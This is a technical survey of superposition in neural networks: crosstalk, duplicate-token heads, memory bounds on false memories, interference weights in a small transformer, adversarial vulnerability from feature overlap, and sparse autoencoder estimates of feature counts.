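The weights and attention patterns of these two heads make it fairly clear how they avoid false positives. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that both attend almost entirely to tokens identical to the current one, including the current token itself. If that token has appeared once before, L0H5 splits its attention about evenly between the two copies. If it is new, nearly all the attention stays on the token itself, leaving little for the prefix. Balogh's measurements fit this account, since the first copy of a repeated word received 0.48 of the attention from L0H1 and 0.45 from L0H5.

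A short calculation shows how false positives can still increase with the number of tokens. Suppose a new token's score with itself is higher by g than its score with each of the k tokens in the prefix. Ignoring the padding, the softmax gives the prefix a share of

k / (k + e^g)

This exceeds 0.1 when g is less than ln(9k), which is 3.8 for k = 5 tokens, 5.2 for 20 and 7.4 for 180. A head with a gap of 8 would produce no false positives at any length in the experiment. If the gap varies from probe to probe, the false-positive rate rises with k and levels off at 100%. Gaps below 3.8 on 63% of probes and below 5.2 on 97% would produce L1H11's rates. A false-positive rate that rises with k and levels off is therefore not evidence of limited storage.

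The 64 dimensions do limit how well a head can distinguish the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The resulting errors should depend on which tokens are similar, which is the subject of Balogh's clearest result. The test used 1,284 sentences in which the second occurrence of a word was either an exact repeat or a different word with a chosen similarity to it. The substitutes for "chapter" ranged from "sections", where the cosine between the two embeddings was 0.9, to "sulfur", where it was 0.1. L1H11 made false positives on 85% of words at a cosine of 0.9, 17% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.4. L0H5's rate was 37% at 0.9 and zero by 0.5.

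In an ordinary Bloom filter, an item's similarity to members of the set does not affect its chance of being a false positive. Balogh compares the attention heads to distance-sensitive Bloom filters, which Kirsch and Mitzenmacher designed in 2006 to detect whether an item is close to a member of the set. The simpler explanation for the heads' sensitivity to similarity is that attention scores are inner products, so similar vectors get similar scores. Under either explanation, an average false-positive rate would hide most of the variation between tokens.

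The heads do favor repeated tokens, and similar heads are fairly common. On 761 passages from Wikipedia, the three remaining heads gave repeated tokens 23 to 54 times as much attention as other tokens. Balogh found 3 similar heads in GPT-2 medium, 27 in GPT-2 large and 4 in Pythia-160M, a small open model from another family. However, L3H0 also passed the tests that identified these heads, and Balogh reports the fixed-length test only for GPT-2 small. The heads also do more than detect repeats. Replacing the outputs of the original four with their averages raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9% on sentences with repeated words and by 13% on sentences without them.

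Balogh suggests that false positives in these heads could warn of hallucination using little compute, but did not test this. The heads detect whether a token is in the context, but many hallucinations concern facts that a model should have learned in training.

### The memory needed per fact

In the membership test that Guo and Li analyse, k of the m plausible statements are facts. These follow no pattern, so a model can know them only by memorising them. The model gives every statement a score between 0 and 1. Let P be the distribution of scores on facts and Q the distribution on non-facts. Their divergence is

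KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log₂(P(s)/Q(s))

where the sum runs over the possible scores s. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if the facts have scores that are rare among non-facts.

The theorem holds in the limit where k grows and k/m shrinks to zero. For given bounds on the average error on facts and on non-facts, the memory needed per fact is the smallest divergence of any pair P and Q that meets both bounds. No design can use less memory, and some designs come arbitrarily close to this minimum. If only one pair reaches the minimum, the scores of every optimal design converge to that pair. "Memory" means the number of bits of information the weights contain about which statements are facts, which can be far smaller than the size of the weights.

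The divergence is enough because the model can find a random score list that suits the facts and store only its number. Everyone can generate the same long series of lists without storing them, as with hash functions, and each list gives every statement a score drawn from Q. The chance that the scores of the k facts look like draws from P is about 2^(−k·KL(P‖Q)), so a search through about 2^(k·KL(P‖Q)) lists should find one that works. Storing the number of that list takes k·KL(P‖Q) bits.

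Adding up the information that the scores give about membership shows that no design can use less memory. Almost every statement is a non-fact, so a typical score on a non-fact gives almost no information. A fact with score s contributes about log₂(P(s)/Q(s)) bits, and the average over the facts is the divergence.

A one-sided filter, such as a Bloom filter, always accepts the facts and accepts a non-fact with probability ε. P then puts all its weight on the score 1, and Q gives that score probability ε. The sum has a single term,

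KL(P‖Q) = 1 · log₂(1/ε)

This is the known minimum of log₂(1/ε) bits per item, where ε is the error rate. A random list assigns a 1 to all k facts with probability ε^k, so finding one that does takes about (1/ε)^k lists.

The theorem also covers models that forget some facts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, remembering every fact takes 6.6 bits per fact, while forgetting 10% of them lowers this to 5.5 bits. As m grows without limit, a model with finite memory per fact cannot reduce false positives to zero unless it rejects everything, so there is no reverse Bloom filter that makes false negatives but no false positives. With a finite m, a model can avoid all errors, but this can take a lot of memory, as the experiments show.

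### Why some non-facts score as high as facts

Language models are usually trained with log loss. For a score of s, the loss is −ln s on a fact and −ln(1 − s) on a non-fact, so a confident error produces a large loss. Guo and Li prove that the best solution for a model with too little memory is to give all facts the same high score, rather than give moderate scores to uncertain statements. A fraction q of the non-facts also get exactly that high score, and all other non-facts get 0.

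The divergence depends only on how common the facts' scores are among non-facts. If no fact shares a non-fact's score, changing that score to 0 lowers the loss without requiring more memory. The proof shows that it is best for the facts and the remaining non-facts to all have the same score. If q is the fraction of non-facts with that score, the memory needed is log₂(1/q) bits per fact. The available memory therefore determines q, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

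With 2 bits per fact, q, the fraction of non-facts that receive the same high score as the facts, is 1/4. If facts and non-facts have equal total weight in the loss, the best value for that score is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and the average loss is 0.31. If the model instead used the same 2 bits per fact to forget half of the facts and recognise the other half more reliably, only 1.6% of non-facts would share the high score. But the forgotten facts would look like ordinary non-facts. The best score for both would be about 0.34, and the average loss would be 0.51, compared with 0.69 without any memory.

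The false statements with high scores have the same scores as the facts, so any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts these statements.

### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first trained two-layer transformers from scratch. The possible statements were all strings of 15 letters, and 15,145 random strings served as the facts. Each network output one score per string, and at every training step Guo and Li compared the facts with fresh random non-facts. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. An exact record of the facts would take about 58 bits per fact, far more than any of these networks could store.

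As predicted, some non-facts scored as high as facts. The divergence between the two score distributions was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the observed losses. The networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter, about the same as in earlier work on memorising random data. The predictions were less accurate when the loss gave facts a low weight, because the scores of both facts and non-facts then spread out.

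The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li left its weights unchanged and trained small added matrices, a method called LoRA. The model learned 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or the ISBNs of real books. The false ISBNs had realistic first digits and valid check digits. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably change the trade-off between memory and errors.

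The table gives some of the results. Its last column is calculated from the theorem, not counted from the networks' errors. It shows the share of non-facts that would get the facts' score in the best solution with the same losses.

| Run | Trained parameters per fact | Divergence, bits per fact | Implied share of non-facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, equal weights | 1 | 1.8 | 33% |
| From scratch, facts weighted 4 to 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 40% |
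| Qwen, ISBNs, smaller matrices (average) | 10 | 2.8 | about 19% |
| Qwen, ISBNs, larger matrices, equal weights | 21 | 3.4 | about 13% |

A higher weight on facts improved recall but led to more false positives, and the networks stored less information overall. The Qwen runs had many more trained parameters per fact but stored only about 0.2 to 0.3 bits per parameter. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the memory available for a set of facts, which is the quantity the theorem uses.

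Guo and Li give the facts' share of all strings as 0.3% in the runs behind the two rows for training from scratch. They give the same share for the main experiment, although 15,145 out of 26¹⁵ strings is about one in 10¹⁷. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the results were similar at 3%. At 30%, the divergence was 40% to 45% above the minimum, but the theorem assumes that facts are rare.

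The minimum is the smallest divergence possible for the observed losses, so no result could have fallen below it, but how close the networks came to it is informative. Forgetting half of the facts would give a divergence more than twice the minimum for its losses, so the results rule out that kind of forgetting. They do not test the memory bound itself, because Guo and Li calculated the stored information from the scores and did not measure it separately.

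The task was also simpler than ordinary language modelling. Training included labelled non-facts throughout, and the networks only had to score a string, whereas a language model learns mostly from human-written text and has to generate an answer. A "non-fact" was any string outside the training list, so some of the false ISBNs probably belong to real books.

### Stored facts and active features

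False positives in these experiments have a different cause from crosstalk. Crosstalk depends on the other features active on the same input. Guo and Li's networks scored one string at a time, and their errors came from having to store thousands of other strings in the weights during training.

Crosstalk and false memories also have different remedies. A wider layer would reduce crosstalk by spreading the same features over more dimensions, but it would prevent false memories only if the weights also stored more information about the facts. The theorem applies even to a network whose features are all perpendicular and never interfere. It also does not specify how the weights encode the facts, so a network can fit it without using hash functions or otherwise resembling a Bloom filter.

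The errors may still arise from overlap between facts stored in the network. In a Hopfield network, for example, recalling one pattern picks up traces of the others. An experimenter could separate the effect of the number of stored facts from that of the number of active features by training networks of the same size on different numbers of facts, then varying the number of active features in each trained network while keeping its weights fixed.

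## Crosstalk measured in language models and under attack

Guo and Li's networks made errors because their weights had to store too many facts. Weights also connect features, and these connections interfere if the features share dimensions. Researchers have measured this interference, or crosstalk, by removing single connections from a small language model, and have searched for inputs that make it as harmful as possible.

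### Connections between packed features

Suppose a network writes feature i along the direction aᵢ, and a later layer reads feature j with the vector bⱼ. The inner product ⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩ is the virtual weight from i to j. It comes from multiplying the matrices on the path between the two features, which may include those of an attention head, so no single parameter holds it.

Many such products between different features are useful in a network that computes something, although earlier sections treated all of these products as crosstalk. For example, a feature for French text should raise the scores of French words. Other virtual weights are side effects of packing.

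Some side effects are unavoidable because the rank limit on linear readouts applies here too. A path through d dimensions gives a matrix of virtual weights with rank at most d, while the connections that a task needs may form a matrix of far higher rank. The network can then only approximate that matrix, and the approximation usually has nonzero values where the ideal matrix has zeros. In the running example, there are 10 billion virtual weights between two layers of 100,000 features each, but the two matrices that produce these weights contain only 200 million numbers in total.

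*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrated the effect in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.02. Ideally, each feature would connect only to its own output, giving 100 useful connections and 9,900 weights of zero. In the trained network, some of those 9,900 weights were nonzero.

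To tell useful virtual weights from interference weights, the researchers measured how the loss changed when they removed a weight. They classed a weight as interference if it did not reduce the loss. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between the networks, and the interference weights became more regular but still differed.

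Discarding small weights does not always remove interference. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) had useful and interfering weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions by training the network to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix, instead of copying its input. No version they tried kept all the properties they wanted once fully trained, and they ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

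Sparse recovery requires linear compression, and Olah and colleagues doubt that a network compresses its ideal weights linearly. Compressed sensing may therefore be unable to recover those weights from the compressed version in the network, even though they are sparse. For example, if two features share one dimension in opposite directions and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough. Linear compression would add the weights for the two features, giving 4.

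### A language model with every connection written out

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has a width of 256, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Because single neurons often respond to several things, the researchers replaced them with a transcoder, a network that predicts the neurons' combined output from a sparse set of learned features. The transcoder had 4,096 features, and a separate correction made up for its errors.

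The transformer does not rescale its activations, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. The researchers multiplied out all of these products, turning 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights.

| Connection | Virtual weights, millions |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output token | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Transcoder feature to output token | 16.8 |
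| Attended token or position to output token, through four heads | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position to transcoder feature, through four heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention scores | 104.9 |

Each virtual weight has two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is the average increase in loss after removal, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Both scores are in nats, the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms.

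For a weight w from the current token to output token j, the effectiveness is

½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is 1 when the source token is present and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. If w is 2 but pⱼ is one in a million, the weight scores 0.000002 on each occurrence of the source token. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.02, which is 10,000 times as much.

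### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The researchers' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, written in capitals in the title of an academic paper. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the outputs is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

This weight is harmful every time it has an effect. If token j is not the right answer, removing a weight w towards it changes the loss on that prediction by

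ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−w)))

which is negative for any positive w. "utions" is never the right answer after "IN", so removing the weight would always lower the loss. The gain would be tiny, because other paths already push the probability of "utions" close to zero. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Training cannot set this weight to zero on its own, because the weight is the product of two vectors that are also used in other connections. Changing the vector for "IN" would affect its links to every output token, and changing the vector for "utions" would affect its links from every token and feature. When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell far down the list. The top tokens were plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

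The final prediction depends on several paths. Of the three main ones, the direct path, which includes the position, scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the path through the neurons scores "ATION" highest. Only "E" scores fairly high on all three. A wrong token that scores highest on one path therefore has little effect on the prediction unless it also scores high on the other paths.

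A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text point to parts of Chinese characters and are very helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights on Arabic tokens, and these are ineffective or harmful. Effectiveness is a better guide than size, though helpful and harmful weights still mix at moderate effectiveness, and only the most effective weights are all helpful. In each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

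### How many connections the model needs

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on unseen text. The last column below converts the added loss into the drop in the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Added loss, nats | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
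| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 | 6.8% |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage than pruning by effectiveness at every level. With 99% of the weights removed, which leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, even the version pruned by effectiveness performed much worse.

The researchers estimated the share of helpful weights from a random sample of 7,765, each tested on a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the weights lowered the loss, about 40% raised it, and about 13% had no effect. Many of these average effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the weights clearly help, which amounts to tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model.

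Harmful weights are almost as common as helpful ones, but in the sample their total harm was only about one thirteenth of the total help. Scaled up to the whole model, the harm would be roughly 0.5 nats, while the model improves on uniform guessing by 4.9 nats. This estimate is crude, because a few large weights can dominate such sums and the effect of removing many weights together is not the sum of their individual effects. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harm.

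Based on the same sample, 2.4% of all weights provide 90% of the help, and 13.6% provide 99%. Turner and colleagues suspect that many connections remain because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. If the model works with categories such as languages or parts of speech, one connection between two categories would appear as thousands of connections between tokens.

### Why a false-positive formula misses these weights

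On the direct path, only one token and one position are active at a time, so k is 2. For random directions in 256 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, the normal estimate gives almost no interference, about one false positive per 30,000 inputs across all 4,096 tokens.

The formula estimates how reliably a layer can identify which token is present, and 256 dimensions are plenty for that. The interference arises because the same dimensions must also link each token to its likely successors. The two matrices that produce these links, about 17 million in all, contain only 2.1 million numbers. This constraint is closer to Adler and Shavit's counting bound, which limits how many different computations a set of weights can specify.

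A false-positive rate also counts every wrong reading equally, whereas helpfulness depends on how often the source occurs, what follows it in real text and whether other paths cancel the error. Neither quantity can replace the other, because a weight with no effect on predictions may still produce a false reading, and d, m and k alone do not determine how much a false reading harms predictions.

### Overlap, width and loss

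In the output layers of language models, the mean squared overlap between token vectors falls roughly as 1/d, as the first section described. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* connects this to the well-known finding that loss falls as a power of model size. The researchers trained toy autoencoders with up to 10,240 features and compared weak superposition, in which a network stores only the most frequent features, with strong superposition, in which it stores all of them with overlap. They used a modified form of weight decay to move the networks from one regime to the other.

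Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network doesn't store. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and a network of width d stores the first d features, the frequencies of the rest add up to about d^(1−α). The loss therefore depends strongly on the data. At α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 13%.

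Under strong superposition, the loss comes from crosstalk. When feature directions are well spread, the average squared crosstalk is proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width d halves the loss. The toy models followed this rule for many distributions of feature frequency. When frequencies fell very steeply, rare features with short vectors and large overlaps dominated the loss, which fell faster with width, roughly as d^(−2(α−1)).

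In four families of language models, loss was also nearly proportional to 1/d, which agrees with the formula for average squared crosstalk but not the one for false positives. In the running example, doubling the width halved the crosstalk variance but cut false positives by a factor of 700. If errors after a threshold were the main source of a language model's loss, the loss should fall much faster than 1/d.

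The crosstalk explanation predicts both the exponent and the measured overlaps without depending on the details of word frequencies. This match supports the explanation but does not prove that overlap causes the loss. Wider language models usually also have more layers, the toy models leave out the transformer layers, and other theories also predict power laws.

### Training features to overlap less

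If overlap causes unwanted effects, reducing it should make it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They placed a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features in the middle of the model, so that everything reaching the later layers passed through it. At most 20 features could be active at each token. They trained the autoencoder with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its feature directions, froze these directions, then adjusted the rest of the model to them. The training data were maths word problems.

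The model's width of 2,304 limits what such a penalty can do. The overlap floor means that the average squared overlap of 65,536 unit-length directions cannot be more than 3.5% below that of random directions. Any larger reduction must come from separating learned directions that overlap more than random ones, or from using fewer features. Both may have happened, since overlaps fell as the penalty rose and the strictest setting used only about two thirds as many features as the model without a penalty.

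The main test replaced one first name with another inside the model. Whenever the feature for "Mike" became active, for instance, the researchers turned it off and added the feature for another name. They used 12 names and 30 problems, which gave 3,960 swaps. Ideally, the new name would appear in the answer and nothing else would change. The researchers measured side effects by how much of the original answer's text remained in the same order, as a share of the whole, and by how far the mix of active features shifted. They repeated the test with animals and locations.

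| Concept | Swaps | New concept appears | Text preserved | Shift in active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 3,960 | 62.2% → 74.9% | 0.763 → 0.773 | 0.222 → 0.214 |
| Animals | 320 | 90.6% → 93.4% | 0.761 → 0.819 | 0.259 → 0.246 |
| Locations | 140 | 60.0% → 56.4% | 0.898 → 0.894 | 0.236 → 0.182 |

Each arrow goes from no penalty to the strictest one. The penalty did not noticeably change accuracy on the maths problems with swapped names but raised accuracy on the animal problems from 63% to 73%.

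For locations, the model's behaviour did not improve, even though the active features shifted less. The new location appeared in 56.4% of the 140 swaps, down from 60.0%, but that is a difference of only five swaps and may be chance. The amount of preserved text stayed about the same. Miller and colleagues point out that solutions to these problems often don't mention the location at all, which makes the test a poor one. Their main text reports a significant gain in preserved text for locations, but the detailed results show that gain for animals.

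The evidence on side effects is also mixed for first names. With the two weaker penalties, less text was preserved and the active features shifted more than with no penalty. Only the strictest setting did better than no penalty, and only slightly. The clearest result is that a new name took effect more reliably. A smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B found the same for first names.

The paper also proves an upper limit on side effects. On average over the features, the squared error in the output probabilities after a change of size δ is at most

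½ ‖A‖² (m − 1) μ (kσ² + δ²)

A links the features to the outputs, σ² is the variance of active features, and μ is the mean squared overlap. For unit-length directions, (m − 1)μ is the total squared overlap per feature, which is at least 27 in this autoencoder. The main experiment used an inserted value of 200, so δ² is 40,000. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the limit does not constrain this experiment's result unless A is extremely small. The limit explains why less overlap should help, but it does not predict the measured improvement.

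### Attacks as a search for the worst crosstalk

The inputs so far have been ordinary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, without changing the right answer. For a packed representation, the attacker is searching for an input that a uniform guarantee would have to cover but a per-input guarantee may leave out.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature value a little, with a total change δ of length ε. The reading of feature t then changes by Σᵢ δᵢ⟨aᵢ, aₜ⟩. The most effective attack makes each δᵢ proportional to the overlap ⟨aᵢ, aₜ⟩, so that all the contributions have the same sign. The reading then changes by

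ε √(1 + Σᵢ≠ₜ ⟨aᵢ, aₜ⟩²)

In the running example, the squared overlaps of a typical feature add up to about 99, so the reading changes by 10ε. A change of length 0.05, which is 1.1% of the input's length of √20 (about 4.5), is enough to lift an inactive feature from 0 to the threshold of 0.5. A random change of the same length would typically move the reading by 0.0016. The calculation assumes the attacker can lower values below zero, which real features may not allow.

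The minimum overlap between feature directions limits any defence. For unit-length directions, the squared sensitivity 1 + Σ⟨aᵢ, aₜ⟩² has an average of at least m/d across the features. Rearranging the directions can protect some features, but only by leaving others more exposed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks use overlaps in this way. Their network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it through a narrow linear layer, and then has to name the class with the most evidence. The researchers can recompute the correct answer after each attack, so they know whether the attack fooled the network or changed the correct answer.

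For example, suppose six class directions in two dimensions point at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, and the network chooses the class with the highest linear reading. The best attack for pushing the network from class 1 to class 2, whose directions are w₁ and w₂, changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w₂ − w₁.

| Class | Direction | Evidence before | Evidence after |
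|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 120° | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 180° | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 240° | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 300° | 0.20 | 0.07 |

After the attack, classes 1 and 2 have equal readings of 0.6, and any further push makes the network answer 2, even though class 1 still has by far the most evidence. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 6, which are neither the old answer nor the new one, so the attack looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the directions. If all six directions were perpendicular, the best attack would change only classes 1 and 2, and it would succeed only once class 2 had as much evidence as class 1.

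Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest while limiting the total change. The cosine similarity between predicted and discovered attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored 0. Close agreement was likely because the gradient in a linear network is a weighted mix of the predicted attacks on the different classes.

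An attack designed for one network often works on another, and the theory predicts that this happens when the features in both networks overlap in similar ways. The researchers found that the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features became more similar across networks. They also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, such as 20 dimensions for 100 classes, and report that successful attacks had the predicted structure. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

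In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) made the broader claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy autoencoders with 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often features were active, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, which made the networks easier to attack. When they designed attacks separately for each output feature, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

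The one exception was that vulnerability to a gradient attack dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few contributions to add up. In that case, the overlaps are a better guide to vulnerability than the number of features per dimension.

They also examined ResNet18, an image classifier, with sparse autoencoders. In its last stage, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, an image altered by PGD activated 351, and one altered by a weaker, one-step attack activated 128. An attack that combines many small overlaps should activate more features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more features to describe unusual activations, whatever caused the error. None of these experiments attacked a language model.

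### When training against attacks adds features

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them on attacked inputs should reduce it, and it did in Gorton and Lewis's toy models. Networks made robust by training on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension, and their average overlap was about half that of ordinary networks. The true features of ResNet18 are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured the error of sparse autoencoders instead. With the same number of active features, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that robust networks have fewer features.

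Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the number of features differently and found that it can also rise. They first compute each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and superposition is F/d. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and three others have 10% each, F is only 2.6. In 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, the result correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed from the networks' weights.

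The measure counts each rare or weak feature as less than one, although a rare feature needs as much room as a common one to stay free of interference. It also ignores the angles between feature directions. The absolute numbers depend on the autoencoder's size and settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons.

They applied PGD training of increasing strength to networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. The effect depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every digit task, while networks with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In a version of ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, early layers lost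 up to half of their effective features, and late layers gained up to four times their original number.

Bereska and colleagues propose that a network adds features that help defend it if it has spare capacity, and has to drop some features if it doesn't. Some of their results don't fit this proposal. In some cases, mild training against attacks added features and stronger training removed them, and some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three.

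Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results may still be compatible with this account. Their networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a far harder task, so a loss of features would be expected. The two studies also used different measures, and a change in autoencoder error need not match a change in the effective number of features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that the losses occur because some features are useful on ordinary inputs but easy to disturb, so a network trained against attacks does better without them. To test this, Elimadi trained toy autoencoders with 20 dimensions on 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. At all four activation rates tested, between 10% and 22%, the network trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two lowest rates, a network with ordinary training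 kept all 100 features.

The study's design made this outcome likely. The attacks were a tenth as long as an average input, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. An attack was therefore roughly five to eight times as large as the value of an active weak feature, enough to erase the feature or fake it. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the squared error, because a strong one contributes 900 times as much. The ordinary networks may not have stored the weak features well either, since the study counted a feature as kept if its vector was at least 0.01 long. Elimadi also chose the activation rates from the range in which the two kinds of training gave different results.

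Dropping fragile features could explain why small networks and networks with hard tasks lose features, but not why large networks with easy tasks gain them. If those large networks become more robust while storing more features, their robustness must depend on how the features overlap or how the next layer reads them, which a count of features per dimension does not measure.

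## Whether the quantities in the formulas can be measured

In a real model, the width d is the only input to the formulas in earlier sections that researchers know exactly. They have to estimate the number of possible features m, the number active at once k, the feature directions, and the values and correlations of the active features. Two teams, Miller and colleagues and Gorton and Lewis, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to estimate the networks' features when they studied interference in Gemma 2 and ResNet18.

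### How far an error in k moves the prediction

The normal estimate for random directions shows how accurate these inputs have to be. With d = 1,000, m = 100,000 and a threshold of 0.5, it gives the following numbers.

| Active features, k | Standard deviation of the crosstalk | Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | False positives per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
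| 18 | 0.134 | 3.73 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.141 | 3.54 | 20 |
| 22 | 0.148 | 3.37 | 37 |
| 40 | 0.200 | 2.50 | 620 |

The predicted number of false positives is very sensitive to k, because the false-positive rate varies roughly as e^(−d/(8k)). If the true k is 20, an estimate that is 10% too low halves the prediction, and one that is 10% too high nearly doubles it. The prediction changes by a factor of more than 20,000 between k = 10 and k = 40. An error in m matters much less, since doubling m only doubles the number of false positives.

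The table also assumes that every active feature has the value 1. For other values, Vompa's derivation gives a crosstalk variance of at most Σxⱼ²/d for random directions, so a feature with the value 5 counts as much as 25 features with the value 1. If 19 of the 20 active features have the value 1 and the last has the value 5, the estimated number of false positives rises from 20 to about 860. For non-random directions, the average squared overlap replaces 1/d, and a 10% error in that average has the same effect as a 10% error in k.

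### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a model's activation vector y and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. Its hidden units are called latents, which helps to keep them apart from the model's own features. The SAE computes

z = ReLU(E(y − y₀) − t), ŷ = Dz + y₀

The encoder matrix E has one row per latent, t holds a threshold for each latent, and y₀ is a learned offset. The columns of the decoder matrix D are the learned directions, together called the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

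‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents on each input, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each latent.

Researchers hope that the lowest-loss way to reconstruct the activations is to use the model's own features. The dictionary would then supply the feature directions, its size would estimate m, and the average number of active latents would estimate k.

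### Dictionary size and sparsity are partly choices

The experimenter chooses the dictionary size before training, so it does not measure how many features the model has. For the same language model, Gemma 2 2B, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 latents, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used 32,768, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728. Counting only the latents that ever fire does not solve this problem, because just 0.1% were inactive in the largest of these dictionaries, so the count would still be close to the chosen size.

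The value of k depends on a setting too, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that the wrong setting also changes the learned directions. They built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE set to k = 11 learned the features exactly. At k = 5, it mixed features that tend to occur together, which reduced its mean squared error to 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Choosing the SAE with the lowest error at k = 5 would therefore select the mixed features over the true ones.

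Another proposed guide to choosing k, the number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is the average absolute cosine between pairs of latent directions. In artificial data, this average was lowest at the true k. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rises sharply once k falls below about 200. The SAEs were also most accurate at classifying text from a few latents when k was near 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents, which would be too few by both measures.

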